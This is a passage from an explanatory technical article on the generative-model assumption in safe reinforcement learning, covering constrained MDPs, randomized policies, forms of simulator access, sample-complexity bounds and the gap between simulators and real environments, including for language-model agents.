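# Generative-model assumptions in safe reinforcement learning: simulators, sample complexity and transfer to real environments

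## Constrained decision problems and the generative model

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Safe reinforcement learning adds a cost, which represents crashes, wear or broken rules, and looks for a way of acting that earns high reward while keeping the expected cost within a fixed limit. Much of the theory assumes that the learner has a generative model, which is a simulator that lets it try any action in any situation and returns a random outcome with exactly the same probabilities as the real environment. The term dates from the 1990s and is unrelated to generative AI. Engineers also train robots and vehicles in simulators, but these only approximate the world, so a guarantee for the simulator may not hold in the real environment.

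### Rewards, costs and the limit

The standard setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, the learner picks an action a in the current state s and receives a reward r(s, a), which theorists usually scale to lie between 0 and 1. The environment then moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), which depends only on the current state and action. These probabilities together make up the transition kernel P. A policy π specifies which action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action.

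Later rewards count for less. A discount factor γ, somewhat below 1, shrinks the reward at step t by γᵗ, and the reward return of a policy is the expected discounted total:

R(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The expectation is over the starting state, the transitions and any randomness in the policy. If rewards are at most 1, the return cannot exceed 1/(1−γ). Chi, Chen and Wei (2025) call this bound the effective horizon in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*. At γ = 0.99 it is 100, and roughly the first hundred steps determine the total.

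A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) attaches a cost c(s, a) to each step as well. The cost return C(π) is the expected discounted total of those costs, and the problem is to

maximize R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d,

where d is the cost limit. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write it this way, with a fixed number of steps instead of a discount, and spell out that both returns refer to the true dynamics of the system. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, state the constraint the other way up, as a second reward u whose return must reach a threshold b. Setting c = 1 − u and d = 1/(1−γ) − b turns one form into the other.

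### Why the best safe policy may toss a coin

Suppose a delivery robot can take a slow route, which takes 20 minutes and leads to a crash on 0.5% of trips, or a fast route, which takes 10 minutes and leads to a crash on 1.5%. Its operator accepts a crash rate of up to 1%. The percentages come from *Mixed Strategy for Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Ono, El Chamie and colleagues, 2016), but the robot and the travel times do not. We treat the whole trip as a single decision, where each minute reduces the reward and the cost is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. The cost return is then the crash rate, and d is 0.01.

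The fast route exceeds the crash limit, so a robot that must always take the same route has to take the slow one. A robot that chooses between them by tossing a fair coin before each trip averages 15 minutes, five fewer than the slow route, and crashes on 1% of trips, the most the limit allows. On a chart of travel time against crash rate, each route is a point, and coins with different odds give the points on the straight line between them. The limit crosses that line at its midpoint, which corresponds to the fair coin.

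An MDP without constraints never needs a randomized policy, since some deterministic policy is optimal from every starting state. With constraints, a small amount of randomization is enough. Ono and colleagues prove that a problem with K constraints never requires mixing more than K + 1 plans. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011) credits Feinberg and Shwartz with the related result that, for a single constraint, a fixed starting state and a common discount factor, some optimal policy randomizes in at most one state, between two actions.

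Constraints also make the best policy depend on where the system starts. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives an example with two states, left and right, in which only the immediate step counts and the average cost may not exceed 0. In the left state, the learner can stay, with no reward or cost, or cross over, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. In the right state, it can only stay, for a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. If the system always starts on the left, the learner must never cross. If it starts on the left three times in four, the negative cost of starting on the right offsets some crossings, and the best policy crosses from the left one time in three, even though the left state itself is unchanged. That policy earns 0.5 on average, twice what the best safe deterministic policy earns.

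Randomized policies are hard to defend after an accident, and the same post raises the problem of accountability in uses such as autonomous driving. But ruling out randomness lowers the reward, and even checking whether any deterministic policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, which means no efficient general method is known.

The algorithms behind the theorems return random mixtures of policies. Vaswani and colleagues penalize cost, raising the penalty while the current policy is over the limit and lowering it while the policy is under, and solve an ordinary MDP at each penalty. The user then draws one of the resulting policies at random. Liu, Yang and Vaswani (2025), in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model*, also return a mixture. The guarantee covers the average over the mixture, and a single policy from it may well exceed the limit, just as the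 robot spends half its trips on a route that the operator would not accept every day.

### What an average leaves open

C(π) is an expectation, so it can be low even when some episodes have very high costs. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives an example in which 90 of 100 episodes have zero cost and the other 10 have a cost of 100 each. The mean cost is 10, which is below a limit of 25, but one episode in ten has a cost four times the limit.

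Trained policies show the same pattern. Tetteh and Fleming ran each policy for 100 episodes and added up the undiscounted costs. On one simulated navigation task, constrained policy optimization (CPO), a standard safe-learning algorithm, had a mean cost of 19 against a limit of 25, but the worst tenth of its episodes averaged 139. Its return was only 2.9, while three other algorithms reached about 25 but exceeded the limit even on average.

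Even an exactly optimal policy can behave this way, so imperfect training is not the only cause. In a toy problem from *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021), the learner can either repeat an action that brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage, or stop. Under a limit of c on expected damage, the optimal policy repeats the action with probability c/(1+c) each time. When c = 5, this probability is 5/6, so about one episode in six ends with no damage and about one in six ends with ten units or more, double the limit. Under a hard limit of five, the learner would take the action five times and then stop in every episode.

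Some formulations are stricter. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes one in which the discounted cost of an episode must stay under the threshold with probability 1. The method in *SteinGate* (2026) transforms the total cost of each episode before averaging, so that many safe runs no longer cancel out a few catastrophic ones. Theorists still use the plain average partly because it is tractable. Both returns are linear in how often the policy visits each pair of state and action, so a CMDP with a known kernel reduces to a linear program, which standard software solves well.

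### The oracle and the form of the guarantees

The transition kernel P is rarely known. Liu and colleagues define a generative model as an oracle that returns an independent sample of the next state from P(· | s, a) for any state-action pair (s, a). The learner can query any pair, in any order and any number of times, without first having to reach the state.

The simplest algorithm first queries the oracle N times for every state-action pair, which takes N·S·A queries with S states and A actions. It uses the observed frequencies as its estimate of the transition kernel. For example, if 15 of 1,000 simulated trips on the fast route end in a crash, it estimates the crash probability as 1.5%. The algorithm then solves the CMDP as though the estimated kernel were exact. An algorithm's sample complexity is the number of queries it needs before its output is good enough.

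"Good enough" has to allow for bad luck, since the same thousand trips might by chance have shown 10 crashes or 20. The theorems therefore take the form "with probability at least 1−δ, the returned policy is within ε of the best". Here δ bounds the chance that the training samples are so unrepresentative that the guarantee fails. It does not cover the randomness of later episodes, which the expectation in C(π) averages over, so a robot can still crash on 1% of its trips even when the guarantee holds.

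Vaswani and colleagues distinguish two versions of the goal. Write π* for the best policy within the limit and π̂ for the policy that the algorithm returns. Relaxed feasibility asks for

R(π̂) ≥ R(π*) − ε and C(π̂) ≤ d + ε.

The tolerances on reward and cost may differ. Strict feasibility keeps the reward condition but tightens the cost condition to C(π̂) ≤ d. If the robot's operator tolerates a crash rate 0.2 percentage points above the limit, the robot can take the fast route on 70% of its trips, with an average trip time of 13 minutes and a crash rate of 1.2%. Under strict feasibility, it can take the fast route on at most 50% of its trips.

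A learner that knows the crash rates only approximately cannot aim at exactly 1% and be confident of strict feasibility. It has to aim lower, and the room it has for doing so is the Slater constant ζ, the gap between the limit and the cost of the safest policy:

ζ = d − min C(π)

For the robot, ζ is half a percentage point. If the operator had set the limit at 0.5%, ζ would be zero, and no finite number of simulated trips could reliably confirm that even the slow route stays within it. Vaswani and colleagues prove that strict feasibility requires many samples when ζ is small, while relaxed feasibility requires about as many as an unconstrained problem.

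### Where the assumption came from

The idea dates from the late 1990s, when Kearns and Singh, in *Finite-Sample Convergence Rates for Q-Learning and Indirect Algorithms*, wanted to compare algorithms that first estimate the kernel with algorithms that learn a policy directly. Earlier convergence results took the learner's experience from an arbitrary exploration policy, so they did not separate how well the learner explores from how well it uses what it finds. To separate the two, Kearns and Singh introduced a "parallel sampling" subroutine that returns one random next state for every state-action pair each time it is called. It represents an ideal explorer that visits every pair in turn. They acknowledged that in a given MDP there may be no real policy that comes close to this, because some states may be very hard to reach.

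With this device they showed that both kinds of algorithm find a near-optimal policy after a number of transitions that grows only slightly faster than the number of states. That is far too little data to estimate the kernel accurately.

In *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (2001, first published in 1999), Kearns, Mansour and Ng defined the generative model in its present form, as a black box that handles one query at a time. They placed it between a full table of probabilities and "irreversible" experience, in which the learner follows one continuous path and cannot go back. Their algorithm samples each action a fixed number of times from the current state and repeats this from every state it reaches, down to a set depth. It then averages the results back up the tree to choose one action. The work per decision does not depend on the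 number of states, but it grows exponentially with the horizon.

Kakade's doctoral thesis, *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning* (2003), made the number of calls to a sampling model its central quantity and compared the generative model with weaker forms of access, down to a single unbroken run of experience. Work on the constrained problem came much later. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025), which extends the approach from discounted totals to long-run averages, lists work on CMDPs with a generative model from 2021 onward.

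The assumption still appeals to theorists for the same reason: it removes the problem of exploration and leaves only the statistical question of how much data a good decision requires. Chi and colleagues defend it on this ground even where no simulator exists, as a source of benchmarks and fundamental limits. A learner with the oracle can imitate any learner that acts in the environment step by step, so a lower bound on the number of oracle samples is also a lower bound on the number of steps of real experience.

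### A simulator that is the task, and one that stands in for it

All these theorems assume that the trained policy will face exactly the environment that supplied the samples. This assumption is easy to overlook because it is made through notation. The oracle draws its samples from P, and R(π) and C(π) are expectations under the same P.

In some tasks, the simulator is the environment in which the policy will be used. Liu and colleagues give the example of Atari games, where the aim is to win the game that the simulator runs. They contrast this with CARLA, a driving simulator for training autonomous vehicles, which is a proxy for real roads. The transition kernel of real roads differs from the one in CARLA's code, so a theorem about a policy trained in CARLA still holds for driving in CARLA but doesn't by itself cover driving on real roads.

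Kakade similarly distinguished fully known environments, such as chess, Go or backgammon, from those with unknown dynamics. In a game with known rules, a simulated move provides no new information, so the number of samples measures computation. Where the dynamics are unknown, samples from the physical system provide information the learner could not have computed. A driving simulator fits neither case well, because its samples are computed, as in chess, but the dynamics of real driving remain unknown.

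The usual measure of the difference between two kernels at a given state and action is the total variation distance,

TV(P, P⁰) = ½ Σ | P(s′) − P⁰(s′) |,

where the sum runs over all next states. It equals the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event. Suppose that the fast route has a crash rate of 1.5% in the simulator and 2.5% in reality. The distance is then 0.01, which looks negligible. Yet the coin-tossing robot, exactly at its limit of 1% in the simulator, now crashes on 1.5% of its real trips. More queries do not help. A million simulated trips would shrink the sampling error to almost nothing and establish very precisely that the rate is 1.5%.

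*PAC Reinforcement Learning with an Imperfect Model* (2020) proves that, in the worst case, a simulator with an error at just one state-action pair can be useless if the learner does not know which pair it is. The amount of real experience the learner needs can still grow with the total number of states. The proof relies on specially constructed instances, and the paper also gives natural conditions that exclude them and under which an imperfect simulator reduces the amount of real data needed.

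## What different simulators let a learner do

A simulator can reproduce the real dynamics exactly without being a generative model. The generative model assumed in the theorems lets the learner sample transitions from any state, while many simulators can only start a new episode or return to a state the learner has already reached. Theorists call these different forms of access. The form of access matters little when a problem has few states, but in problems with very many states it can determine whether learning takes a feasible number of samples.

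### Five forms of access

Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025), in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish five forms:

| Access | The learner submits | The learner receives | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative model | any state and action | a random next state and the reward | small tables of states, text generation |
| Hybrid resets | a policy and a start, which can be a visited state or a random draw from a given distribution | the episode from there on | a game emulator with a library of saved positions |
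| Local simulator | a policy and a state it has already visited | the episode from there on | Atari emulators, physics engines |
| Resets to a given distribution | a policy and a request for a random start from that distribution | the episode from there on | a driving simulator that loads recorded scenes at random |
| Online access | a policy | a whole episode from the usual start | physical robots, live websites |

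Other papers call the generative model "random access" and the local simulator "local access" or "local planning". In all five cases the learner can also run ordinary episodes from the usual start.

The order in the table is only a rough ranking. A learner with a generative model can do everything that a local simulator allows, since it can query any state, including those it has visited. Resets to a given distribution let the learner start from states that someone has already identified as useful, which a learner with only a generative model would have to find itself. Krishnamurthy and colleagues introduced hybrid resets, which combine these resets with a local simulator and are more useful than a generative model for some problems.

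### What keeps the stronger forms out of reach

Generative models are rare outside small problems because the learner often doesn't know which states exist. Yin, Thiagarajan and colleagues (2023) give two examples in *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning*. To query a simulator of a robot arm, the learner would have to specify physically possible positions and velocities. To query a video game, it would have to supply an image the game could show, and almost no arrangement of pixels is such an image.

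A local simulator avoids this problem, since any state the learner has visited must be possible. It only needs a way to save and restore its state. Atari emulators have built-in functions for this, and physics engines such as MuJoCo let a program read positions and velocities and write them back later.

Some of the state is easy to miss, however. The Atari agents of Yin and colleagues see a stack of the last four frames, which the emulator's save function does not include. The researchers had to save the stack separately, or a restored game would have shown the agent frames from another moment. A saved state can also contain too much. If it includes the state of the random number generator, repeating an action after a restore gives the same outcome every time, whereas the theorems assume independent samples.

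Nobody can return a physical robot to an exact earlier state. After a fall, someone can put it back in roughly the same pose, but the battery, joints and floor will have changed a little. At best this resembles a random start from some distribution, and usually the learner has only online access. This matters for safety because a learner with a local simulator can return to the moment before a crash and try hundreds of alternatives, whereas a robot would have to get into the same danger again to try each one.

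A learner may also lose access to the simulator when training ends. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, by contrast used its simulator both in training and during matches. In *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning*, Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin (2024) call a policy "non-executable" if it must query the simulator to choose an action. Most of their results concern policies that run without the simulator. A robot with little time to react needs a policy of this kind.

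### Small tables and large state spaces

The combination lock is the standard example for comparing forms of access. An episode has H steps, each with one right action and one wrong one. The learner receives a reward only if it chooses correctly at every step, and it cannot recover from a mistake within the episode. With 50 steps, random play succeeds about once in 10¹⁵ episodes.

If the learner can recognize states, online access is enough. The lock has two states per step, on track and off track, so it has about 200 state-action pairs. A learner that assumes the best about every untried pair will try at least one new pair in each failed episode, so it opens the lock after at most about 200 failures. A generative model would let it query the same 200 pairs directly, which saves few samples. Theorists have shown that, for tabular problems in general, online learners need essentially no more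 samples than learners with a generative model.

If the learner sees a camera image instead of a state number, and practically never sees the same image twice, it can no longer tell whether it is still on track, so a record of which actions it has tried in which state is useless. Theorists call this setting a Block MDP. A few hidden states generate the observations, and each state has its own, possibly enormous, set of images. The learner has to generalize from one image to another, usually with a neural network. Theorists represent its prior knowledge as a class of candidate policies or value functions, and they aim for a sample complexity that depends on the logarithm of the size of that class and not on the number of images.

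Yin and colleagues showed in experiments that a local simulator can help neural networks a lot. Their method usually restarts from the visited state about which the learner is most uncertain. One test was Deep Sea, a 50-by-50 grid that works like a combination lock. With online access, three of four learning algorithms earned almost no reward in 300,000 steps, while all four did much better with local access. Local access mattered here because the networks explored poorly. A good tabular learner would have succeeded with online access, since the grid has only 2,500 squares.

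Local access raised one algorithm's average score on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from 4,421 points to 6,235, compared with a human average of 4,753. Players of this game must perform long sequences of actions before they score. Local access made no clear difference on Venture, where rewards come more often.

### The value of a second look

Mhammedi and colleagues proved that a local simulator is enough for learning in a broad class of problems with very many states. Their learner starts with a set of candidate functions, one of which must be the optimal value function Q*(s, a). This function gives the largest expected total reward obtainable after taking action a in state s.

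The environment must also have low "coverability", C. This means that there is a single distribution over state-action pairs such that no policy visits any pair with more than C times the probability the distribution assigns to it. The learner doesn't need to know this distribution. In a Block MDP, C is at most the number of hidden states times the number of actions, however many images there are.

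The SimGolf algorithm picks the most optimistic remaining candidate value function, follows it for an episode and then discards candidates that conflict with the data. It tests candidates for consistency, since a correct candidate's value for a state and action must equal the reward plus, on average, its value for the best action in the next state.

This test is unreliable when it uses only one observed next state. Suppose an action brings no immediate reward and leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 1. The correct candidate predicts 0.5 and has a squared error of 0.25 whichever state follows. A wrong candidate that also predicts 0.5 but values both next states at 0.7 has a squared error of only 0.04, so it looks better than the correct one.

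A local simulator solves the problem. The learner returns to the same state, repeats the action many times and averages the results, and the correct candidate's error shrinks to almost nothing while the wrong one's stays at 0.04. An online learner with camera images can't do this, because it never gets to the same state again. Earlier online algorithms avoided the difficulty with much stronger assumptions about the candidate class. Up to logarithmic factors, SimGolf needs at most

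H⁵ C² log(N/δ) / ε⁴

samples, where N is the number of candidates. The number of states does not appear.

This result gave the first general guarantee for Block MDPs with background noise that the learner's actions do not affect, such as traffic passing behind a robot. Earlier methods needed extra assumptions, such as that the hidden states change deterministically.

SimGolf has to search the whole class for the most optimistic candidate, and nobody knows how to do that efficiently in general. Mhammedi and colleagues give a second algorithm that is computationally efficient but needs stronger assumptions. They also conjecture, but have not proved, that online access would fail under the same conditions, so the theorem does not establish that the local simulator is necessary.

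The coverability condition matters, though. *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability* (2025) reviews cases where Q* is a weighted sum of known features and learning still takes exponentially many samples. The review includes lower bounds for online, local and random access.

### Problems that a generative model does not solve

A learner may instead start from a class of candidate policies, which is weaker knowledge because policies specify actions but not how much reward to expect. Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, shows that a generative model then has no great advantage over a local simulator in the worst case over all environments. The same property of the policy class determines how many samples the learner needs with either one. Online access can require far more samples.

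That worst case is often exponential, and low coverability does not prevent this in general, even with a generative model. Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved this by constructing combination locks with a coverability of 2 for which any deterministic algorithm that returns a policy from the class needs a number of samples exponential in H. This holds even when the class contains the optimal policy and the best one-step improvement of every policy in it.

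The lock is hard to solve because each state has so many possible images. In a lock with 50 steps, each on-track state has about 2⁵⁰ images and each off-track state about 2¹⁰⁰. The learner may query any image, but it can't tell which ones are on track, and a random pick is on track about once in 10¹⁵ tries. Starting from the beginning doesn't help, because the learner finds out whether all its actions were right only from the final reward. If the learner had a manageable class of candidate value functions, it could solve the same lock with just a local simulator. Prior knowledge can therefore matter more than the type of simulator access.

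With a good reset distribution, the learner doesn't have to search for on-track images. If the policy class also contains all one-step improvements, a classical algorithm that works backwards from the last action learns from a polynomial number of samples. If the class lacks some of those improvements, resets can fail, as Krishnamurthy and colleagues show with a lock that has decoy states. A quarter of the restarts land on track, and half land off track, where the reward is a coin toss. The remaining quarter land in decoys, where the final rewards are reversed. Every fixed sequence of actions then earns the reward half the time, so the restarts give the learner no information about the right one.

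This example depends on starting states that no real episode could reach and on a policy class that lacks the optimal policy. The paper leaves open whether the impossibility extends to classes that contain the optimal policy.

With hybrid resets, the learner can identify the decoys. It returns to a single image from the last step, tries both actions many times, and can tell from the rewards whether the image is on track, off track or a decoy. Once it has sorted the images from the last step, it can sort those from the step before, and so on back to the start. The algorithm uses this idea to build a small table that predicts the return of every candidate policy to within ε. For Block MDPs with a suitable reset distribution, the number of samples it needs is polynomial in the number of hidden states, the number of actions, H, 1/ε and the logarithm of the number of policies. The lock that a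 learner can't solve efficiently with a generative model is also a Block MDP, so it becomes tractable if the designer supplies starts from both on-track and off-track states.

### Safe policies from a local simulator

All these results concern reward alone. The impossibility results also hold for constrained problems, since a CMDP in which every cost is zero is an ordinary MDP. The algorithms need extra work to handle constraints, and *Confident Natural Policy Gradient for Local Planning in qπ-realizable Constrained MDPs* (Tian, Yang and Szepesvári, 2024) does that work for one setting with a local simulator. It allows infinitely many states, but assumes that a designer has described each state-action pair by k numerical features and that, under every policy, the expected future reward and the expected future cost are both weighted sums of those features.

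The algorithm keeps a "core set" of informative state-action pairs. It resets the simulator to each pair, follows the current policy from there and fits the weights to the results by least squares. If it reaches a state whose features the core set does not cover, it adds the new pair and collects the missing data. The set never grows much beyond k pairs, which is why the sample bound does not depend on the number of states. Like the tabular algorithms, it adjusts a penalty on cost as it runs and returns a random mixture of policies.

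Up to logarithmic factors, the number of queries is at most

k² / (ε³ ζ³ (1−γ)¹¹) for relaxed feasibility, and

k² / (ε³ ζ⁶ (1−γ)¹⁴) for strict feasibility.

Strict feasibility again means aiming below the limit, so its bound depends more strongly on the Slater constant ζ. Halving ζ multiplies the relaxed bound by 8 and the strict bound by 64. The user can also replace a tiny ζ with ε to get a bound that does not depend on ζ, but only under relaxed feasibility.

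The bounds are far too large to be practical estimates. At γ = 0.99, the horizon factors alone are 10²² and 10²⁸. The bounds are still useful because they establish that the number of queries grows polynomially and does not depend on the number of states.

Both guarantees also depend on how accurate the weighted sums of features are. The relaxed guarantee degrades in proportion to the error, while the strict guarantee of Tian and colleagues holds only if the error is at most about εζ²(1−γ)³/(1+√k). With γ = 0.99 and ζ = 1, that limit is less than a millionth of ε.

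### Language models and the world around them

Text generation is unusual because it has a huge state space and yet an exact generative model is available. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) describe it as an MDP in which the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token, a word or part of a word. The next state is the old text with the token added, so the dynamics are deterministic and known. The learner can enter any prefix and continue from there. Only the reward is unknown, such as whether a proof checker will accept the finished answer.

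Returning to a prefix can save a lot of computation. Suppose the best policy makes each token of a good 50-token answer twice as likely as the original model does. The whole answer is then 2⁵⁰ times as likely, and a learner that only samples complete answers from the original model may need about 10¹⁵ attempts to find it. A learner that explores from promising prefixes faces a factor of only 2 at each token.

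Foster and colleagues give an algorithm whose running time depends on the factor per token, if the best policy has a simple form in terms of known features. The algorithm also works in other MDPs with that structure, if the learner can return to states it has visited.

This exactness applies only to the text the model generates. When a language-model agent sends a message or calls a tool, the next part of its state comes from a user, a program or a website. Developers cannot return these to an earlier state or undo actions such as sending an email. They therefore train and test agents with simulated users and mock websites, which they can restart at will, but the simulated responses follow a different transition kernel from the real ones.

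Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, argue that agent developers are rediscovering a problem that roboticists have studied for years. They define the sim-to-real gap as a policy's score in simulation minus its score in the real environment, and they trace it to four sources:

- **Observations:** real users make typing errors and write in many languages.
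- **Actions:** real collections of tools contain near-duplicates and misleading names.
- **Transitions:** simulated tools return clean answers at once, while real ones time out, refuse requests or send incomplete data.
- **Rewards:** benchmarks often score only accuracy and ignore delays and fees.

Strictly speaking, only a mismatch in transitions changes the kernel P. But an agent with a perfect model of how its tools respond can still fail on requests in other languages if all its training requests were in English.

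The paper is a research agenda, and its numbers come from Luo and colleagues' separate study of tool calls. When requests were switched from English to Chinese, GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% to 28.5%, and Qwen3-Next-80B's rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. The models often understood the request and chose the right tool, but entered a value in Chinese where the software expected English. All five models in the comparison made fewer errors in Igbo than in Chinese, which suggests that a weak grasp of the language was not the main cause. These figures compare two kinds of input on a benchmark, so they measure only one part of the gap between a simulator and live use.

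## How many simulator samples a safe policy needs

When a problem has a small table of states and actions and the learner has an exact generative model, theorists can state how many extra samples the learner needs to satisfy safety constraints. It needs almost none if small violations are permitted, but can need a very large number if they are not.

### The yardstick without constraints

A learner that cares only about reward can find a policy within ε of the best from about

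SA / ((1−γ)³ ε²)

samples. Several algorithms reach this rate, and theorists have proved that none can beat it in the worst case, so Vaswani and colleagues use it as the yardstick for constrained problems. Like the other rates below, it leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

The formula comes from bounding how far sampling error can shift a policy's estimated return. Suppose the learner samples each state-action pair N times. The value of the next state lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ), so an average over N samples is off by up to about 1/((1−γ)√N). If errors of that size added up over the 1/(1−γ) steps that matter, the learner would need N = 1/((1−γ)⁴ε²) to keep the total error within ε.

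That estimate is too pessimistic, because the next state cannot be so unpredictable at every step. The return lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ), which limits its total variance, and the contributions from the individual steps must add up to that total. This limit reduces the error to about 1/√((1−γ)³N). Setting the error equal to ε gives N = 1/((1−γ)³ε²) samples for each of the SA pairs.

In a problem with 100 states, 10 actions and γ = 0.99, returns lie between 0 and 100. For ε = 5, the learner needs 40,000 samples for each of the 1,000 state-action pairs, or 40 million in total.

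### Two difficulties that a cost limit adds

An ordinary MDP has a best policy whatever its transition probabilities are, so a learner can always solve the estimated problem, but an estimated CMDP may have no policy that meets the constraint. Suppose the delivery robot's operator lowers the crash limit to 0.6%. The slow route is safe, because the robot crashes on only 0.5% of trips there. But about one time in four, the robot will crash seven or more times in 1,000 simulated trips on that route, and then neither route will appear to meet the limit.

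HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with Safety Constraints*, solved this problem with a confidence set. Their algorithm samples every state-action pair equally often and forms the set of transition kernels consistent with the data. It then searches for a kernel in this set and a policy that together give the highest reward while keeping the cost under that kernel within the limit. The true kernel is very likely to be in the set, so if the real problem has a safe policy, the search has a solution. However, the chosen kernel may be more favourable than the true one, so the algorithm guarantees only relaxed feasibility, meaning that the policy may slightly exceed the limit in the real problem.

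The other difficulty is that the same samples serve both to choose the policy and to estimate its return, so a policy may come out on top because its samples were lucky. In an unconstrained problem, theorists can control this effect with the Bellman equations, which characterize the optimal policy state by state. Those equations do not characterize the best policy of a CMDP. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues instead required the estimates to be accurate for all policies at once, which is expensive. For episodes of H steps and K constraints, their algorithm needs

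(256/ε²) S² A H³ log(12(K+2)SAH/δ)

samples. The number of constraints hardly matters, since it appears only inside the logarithm. The number of states appears squared.

HasanzadeZonuzy, Kalathil and Shakkottai extended the method to discounted problems in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021). Vaswani and colleagues give the resulting rate as S²A/((1−γ)³ε²), which is S times the yardstick. With 100 states, the constraint therefore appeared to multiply the number of samples needed by 100.

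### An algorithm that puts a price on cost

Vaswani and colleagues removed the extra factor of S with an algorithm that reduces the constrained problem to a series of ordinary ones. In terms of cost, it works as follows:

1. Sample every state-action pair N times and use the observed frequencies as the estimated kernel.
2. Add a tiny random bonus, between 0 and ω, to the reward of each pair.
3. Shift the limit. For relaxed feasibility, loosen it to d + 3ε/8. For strict feasibility, tighten it to d − ε(1−γ)ζ/20.
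4. Solve an ordinary MDP with the estimated kernel and the reward r − λc, where λ is a price on cost that starts at zero. Any standard solver will do.
5. Change the price to λ + η(Ĉ − d′), where Ĉ is the estimated cost of the policy just found, d′ is the shifted limit and η is a step size. Keep the price between zero and a fixed cap, and round it to the nearest point on a fine grid.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for T rounds and return a mixture that gives each of the T policies equal probability.

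In the delivery robot example, λ is the number of minutes the robot would give up to avoid one crash. When λ is zero, the solver picks the fast route, whose crash rate of 1.5% is above the limit of 1%, so λ rises. When λ reaches 1,000, the two routes are equally good, because the fast one takes 10 minutes plus a crash penalty of 15 minutes, and the slow one takes 20 minutes plus a penalty of 5. Just above 1,000, the solver switches to the slow route, whose crash rate of 0.5% is below the limit, so λ falls. The solver then alternates between the routes. Over many rounds it picks each about half the time, which gives the same result as the fair coin.

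The rounds take computing time but no new samples, because the learner reuses the data from the first step. In the example with 100 states, the relaxed version needs on the order of 160,000 rounds, ignoring constant factors.

The algorithm uses the price grid and the random bonuses because the proof needs them. With 10 actions in each of 100 states, there are 10¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, and the earlier method needed many samples because it required accurate estimates for all of them. The new algorithm can only return policies that are optimal at some price on the grid, which has about five million prices in the relaxed version of the example. The random bonuses break ties, so that with high probability each price has a single best policy that beats the alternatives by a clear gap.

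These policies still depend on the samples, so the proof considers one state-action pair at a time and replaces its sampled transitions with a loop that gives a fixed reward. For some value of that reward, the modified problem has the same best policy as the original. Because of the gap, a close approximation to that value is enough, so the proof needs only a finite list of rewards. The resulting policies don't depend on the pair's own samples, so the proof can treat those samples as new data. The bound depends only logarithmically on the number of candidates, and the extra factor of S disappears. Agarwal, Kakade and Yang, and later Gen Li and colleagues, developed this technique for unconstrained problems.

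### What the user gets from a mixture

The guarantee covers only the average over the mixture, so its practical value depends on how the user draws policies from the mixture. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, using a mixture means drawing one policy at the start and following it forever. A company with a thousand robots can draw a policy for each, and the average cost across the fleet will be close to the expected value. But if the owner of a single machine draws a policy whose average cost is above the limit, that machine will keep exceeding it.

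The user can identify the policies that exceed the limit, because the proof by Vaswani and colleagues shows that the estimated cost is accurate for every policy in the mixture. But removing those policies also removes the guarantee on reward, and would leave the robot with the slow route.

Another option is to combine the mixture into one policy that randomizes its actions in each state. If the kernel is known, the user can compute how often the mixture takes each action in each state and choose actions in the same proportions, which leaves both returns unchanged. If the kernel is estimated, the returns stay the same only in the estimated model, and the proof's guarantee of accurate estimates no longer covers the new policy.

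The same gap affects the simpler approach of giving the estimated CMDP to a linear-programming solver. Vaswani and colleagues can prove only the S²A rate for arbitrary solvers, and they leave a better bound to future work. A linear program may well do better than this rate in practice.

### Why a small violation costs no extra samples

Under relaxed feasibility, the algorithm divides the permitted error among four sources. With ε = 5, the reward may fall short of the best by up to 5 points, and each source may contribute up to 1.25 points: the random bonuses, stopping after a finite number of rounds, sampling error in the estimated reward of the best policy, and sampling error in the estimated reward of the returned mixture.

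The cost may exceed the limit by up to 5 points: 1.875 from loosening the limit, 1.25 from stopping early, and 1.875 from sampling error in the mixture's cost. Loosening the limit keeps the truly best policy acceptable in the estimated model, even if its cost looks up to 1.875 points too high. It also ensures that the estimated problem has a solution, which HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues needed a confidence set to guarantee.

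Every estimate therefore has to be accurate to within a fixed fraction of ε. This takes N = 1/((1−γ)³ε²) samples per pair up to constants and logarithms, so the total is

SA / ((1−γ)³ ε²),

the same as the yardstick. No algorithm can do better, since ordinary MDPs are a special case of CMDPs. The Slater constant ζ does not appear. Even if the limit leaves no room at all, the permitted violation creates some.

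### Why strict feasibility costs more

Under strict feasibility, the margin Δ below the limit must be large enough to cover the learner's estimation errors. A large margin reduces reward, so the reward guarantee limits its size.

A simple mixture gives the answer. Start with the best policy within the limit, and replace it with the safest policy on a fraction Δ/ζ of runs. The safest policy's cost is ζ below the limit, so the expected cost of this mixture is at most d − Δ. Its reward is lower than the best by at most Δ/(ζ(1−γ)), since no policy earns more than 1/(1−γ). To keep that loss below ε, the margin can be at most

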